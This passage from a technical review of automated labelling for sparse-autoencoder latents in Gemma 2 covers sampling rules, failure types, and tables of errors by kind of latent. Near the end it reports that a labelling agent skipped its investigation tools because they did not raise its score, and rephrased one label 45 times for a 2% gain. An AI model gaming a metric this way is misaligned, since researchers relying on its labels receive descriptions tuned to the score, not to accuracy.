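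Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that labels scored lower for latents that fired more often. They gave their explainer top examples, examples from each quantile and random non-activating passages, so combining these types of evidence didn't remove the problem. They trained their own dictionaries, with 131,000 latents, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The model and type of dictionary are close to Gemma Scope's, but the results are not for Gemma Scope itself.

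Average scores can hide this weakness. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents and 50 of them fire on a typical token. Suppose also that 20 latents in the dictionary each fire on 30% of tokens. Those 20 are 0.015% of the dictionary but account for 12% of all activations. A random test set of 500 latents would usually contain none of them. Smith and colleagues therefore also weight scores by how often each latent fires.

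Detection becomes impractical for these latents as well. If a latent fires independently on 30% of tokens, the chance that a 32-token passage contains no activation is $0.7^{32}$, or about one in 90,000. A corpus of 10 million tokens would have three or four such passages, but the test needs 100. Activations usually cluster, so a real corpus would have more of these passages. Fuzzing suits these latents better because it tests individual tokens.

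### Latents that fire rarely

For rare latents, the corpus matters more than the sampling rule. All three rules select the same passages when a latent has 40 or fewer activating passages, and a latent needs 140 to fill both the explainer's prompt and the usual test. In the smaller Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which has about 16,000 latents, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 30% in the 131,072-latent dictionary. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary has learned more latents specific to its training data.

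A latent with few examples may get a label that fits one source instead of the concept. If thirty of its forty passages come from the same legal template, the explainer will probably describe the template. The test passages would come from the same corpus, so the label could still score well. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Puri and colleagues found wrong labels for latents whose triggers were missing from their data. They had split the corpus into sentences, which removed line breaks, and several latents in the 65,000-latent dictionary respond specifically to line breaks. For one of these latents, the explainer received unrelated sentences and produced the label "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's examples showed what activated the latent, but the label there, about function definitions in programming, was also wrong.

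A rule that always takes the 1,000 sentences with the strongest activations will return 1,000 sentences even if the latent is zero on all of them, so the latent can end up with a false label. Drawing only from non-zero activations would return no sentences for that latent and leave it unlabeled, which is less misleading.

### Latents that need more than 32 tokens

Suppose a latent fires on "it" only after several paragraphs about a harvest. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer 32-token passages, so it may write a label about pronouns. If the activating token is equally likely to appear anywhere in the passage, a quarter of the passages have fewer than eight tokens before it. All three rules use passages of the same length, so this mislabeling can happen under any of them.

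Top examples may do slightly better if the strongest activations come soon after the subject is mentioned. This is a guess, and no study has compared the rules on such latents.

Longer context seems to matter for many latents. When Paulo and colleagues ran the language model on 256 tokens at a time, 15% of the latents in the large dictionary never fired. With 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never fired. The difference is about 13,000 latents per layer, some of which may need more than 256 tokens of context.

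Tian and colleagues excluded about 36% of latents in a separate set of smaller dictionaries, for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, because too many of the shortened snippets no longer activated them. Not all of these latents depend on distant text, since shortening can also push a weak activation just below the threshold.

Paulo and colleagues report that slightly changing the length of the passages made no significant difference to median scores, but a minority of latents could still have been strongly affected. Detection scores wouldn't reveal the right label if the scorer is also given only 32 tokens, because those tokens don't show whether the article was about a harvest. Both the explainer and the scorer would need longer passages.

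### Latents better described by their output

Latent 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was 0.6. The latent activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of sentence. An explainer given only those sentences has to infer what the model is about to predict.

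Changing how examples are chosen doesn't show the explainer which output tokens a latent promotes. Strong activations may come from passages where the next-word prediction is more certain, so top examples could make the next word easier to spot, but this is untested. Showing the explainer the promoted tokens is more direct.

Paulo and colleagues test such labels with an intervention score. They let the model write once normally and once with the latent's activation increased, then measure how much more probable the label becomes after a language model has read the altered text:

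$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

where $z$ is the label. In layer 32, latents with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Some latents that look uninterpretable from their activating passages therefore have a recognisable effect on the output.

Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Labels that listed a latent's ten most promoted words scored 0.29 for faithfulness and 0.38 for clarity, while labels from strongly activating sentences scored 0.21 and 0.57. But FADE tests faithfulness only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5, so an output latent whose label describes its activating text poorly would never be given the test that could identify it.

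### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first fifty latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels, and nineteen of the fifty failed. To pass, a label had to cover most activations, be brief, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output.

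| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Output latent not recognised | 7 | A description of the input, when the latent anticipates a word about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", when the tokens all end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 |

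A failure rate of 38% across fifty latents has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 52%. The standards were also strict, since Delphi doesn't give the explainer the output tokens that a latent promotes, which the explainer would need to identify an output latent.

Parkhamchuk and Payne blame seven labels that are too broad or too narrow on relying on the strongest examples. But their post doesn't say how the examples for these labels were sampled, and Delphi can also draw examples at random or by quantile. The study therefore can't show that top-activating sampling caused these seven failures. Even if it did, better sampling would have little effect on unrecognised output latents or wordy labels, which account for ten of the nineteen failures.

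They also say that low sensitivity affects most interpretable latents. Tian and colleagues' figures don't support this, because only 6% of the latents with high label scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

To fix the failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could read examples from different quantiles, test non-activating text and steer the model. Its labels averaged 81% on detection across 27 latents, compared with 85% for Delphi's labels and 58% for those that human experts wrote to meet the five standards. For the latent that anticipates a word about applications, the expert's label scored 55% and Delphi's scored 85.5%, although Delphi's label had missed the latent's effect on the output.

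A latent can be misdescribed even when its label has a good detection score. The agent had tools for investigating output effects but rarely used them, because they didn't raise its score. It rephrased one latent's label 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement.

### Errors by kind of latent

The last column shows whether researchers have measured the error or whether it follows only from how the method works.

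| Kind of latent | Rule most at risk | Typical error | Score that would reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several related senses | Top-activating | Too narrow, with weaker senses missing | Recall in each decile | Measured on the buffer latent |
| Clear peak, vague tail | Random and quantile-stratified | Vague, or about grammar | Detection | Measured on the food latent |
| Unrelated meanings | Top-activating if one meaning is stronger | Names one meaning | Purity, or recall in each decile if the other meaning is weak | Error measured, role of the rule inferred |
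| Tied to a phrase or context | All three | Names the word without its context | Clarity, or detection with hard negatives | Error measured with top examples only |
| Silent on similar text | All three | Covers text that leaves the latent silent | Sensitivity | Silence measured, effect on labels inferred |
| Fires very often | All three | Vague, or based on extreme cases | Fuzzing, reported by firing frequency | Low scores measured with mixed examples |
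| Fires rarely | None in particular | Describes one source or unrelated text | Detection on a larger, different corpus | Measured for missing line breaks, otherwise inferred |
| Needs more than 32 tokens | All three | Names a nearby word | Detection with longer passages | Inferred |
| Better described by its output | All three | Describes the input only | Intervention score or faithfulness | Error measured, role of the rule inferred |
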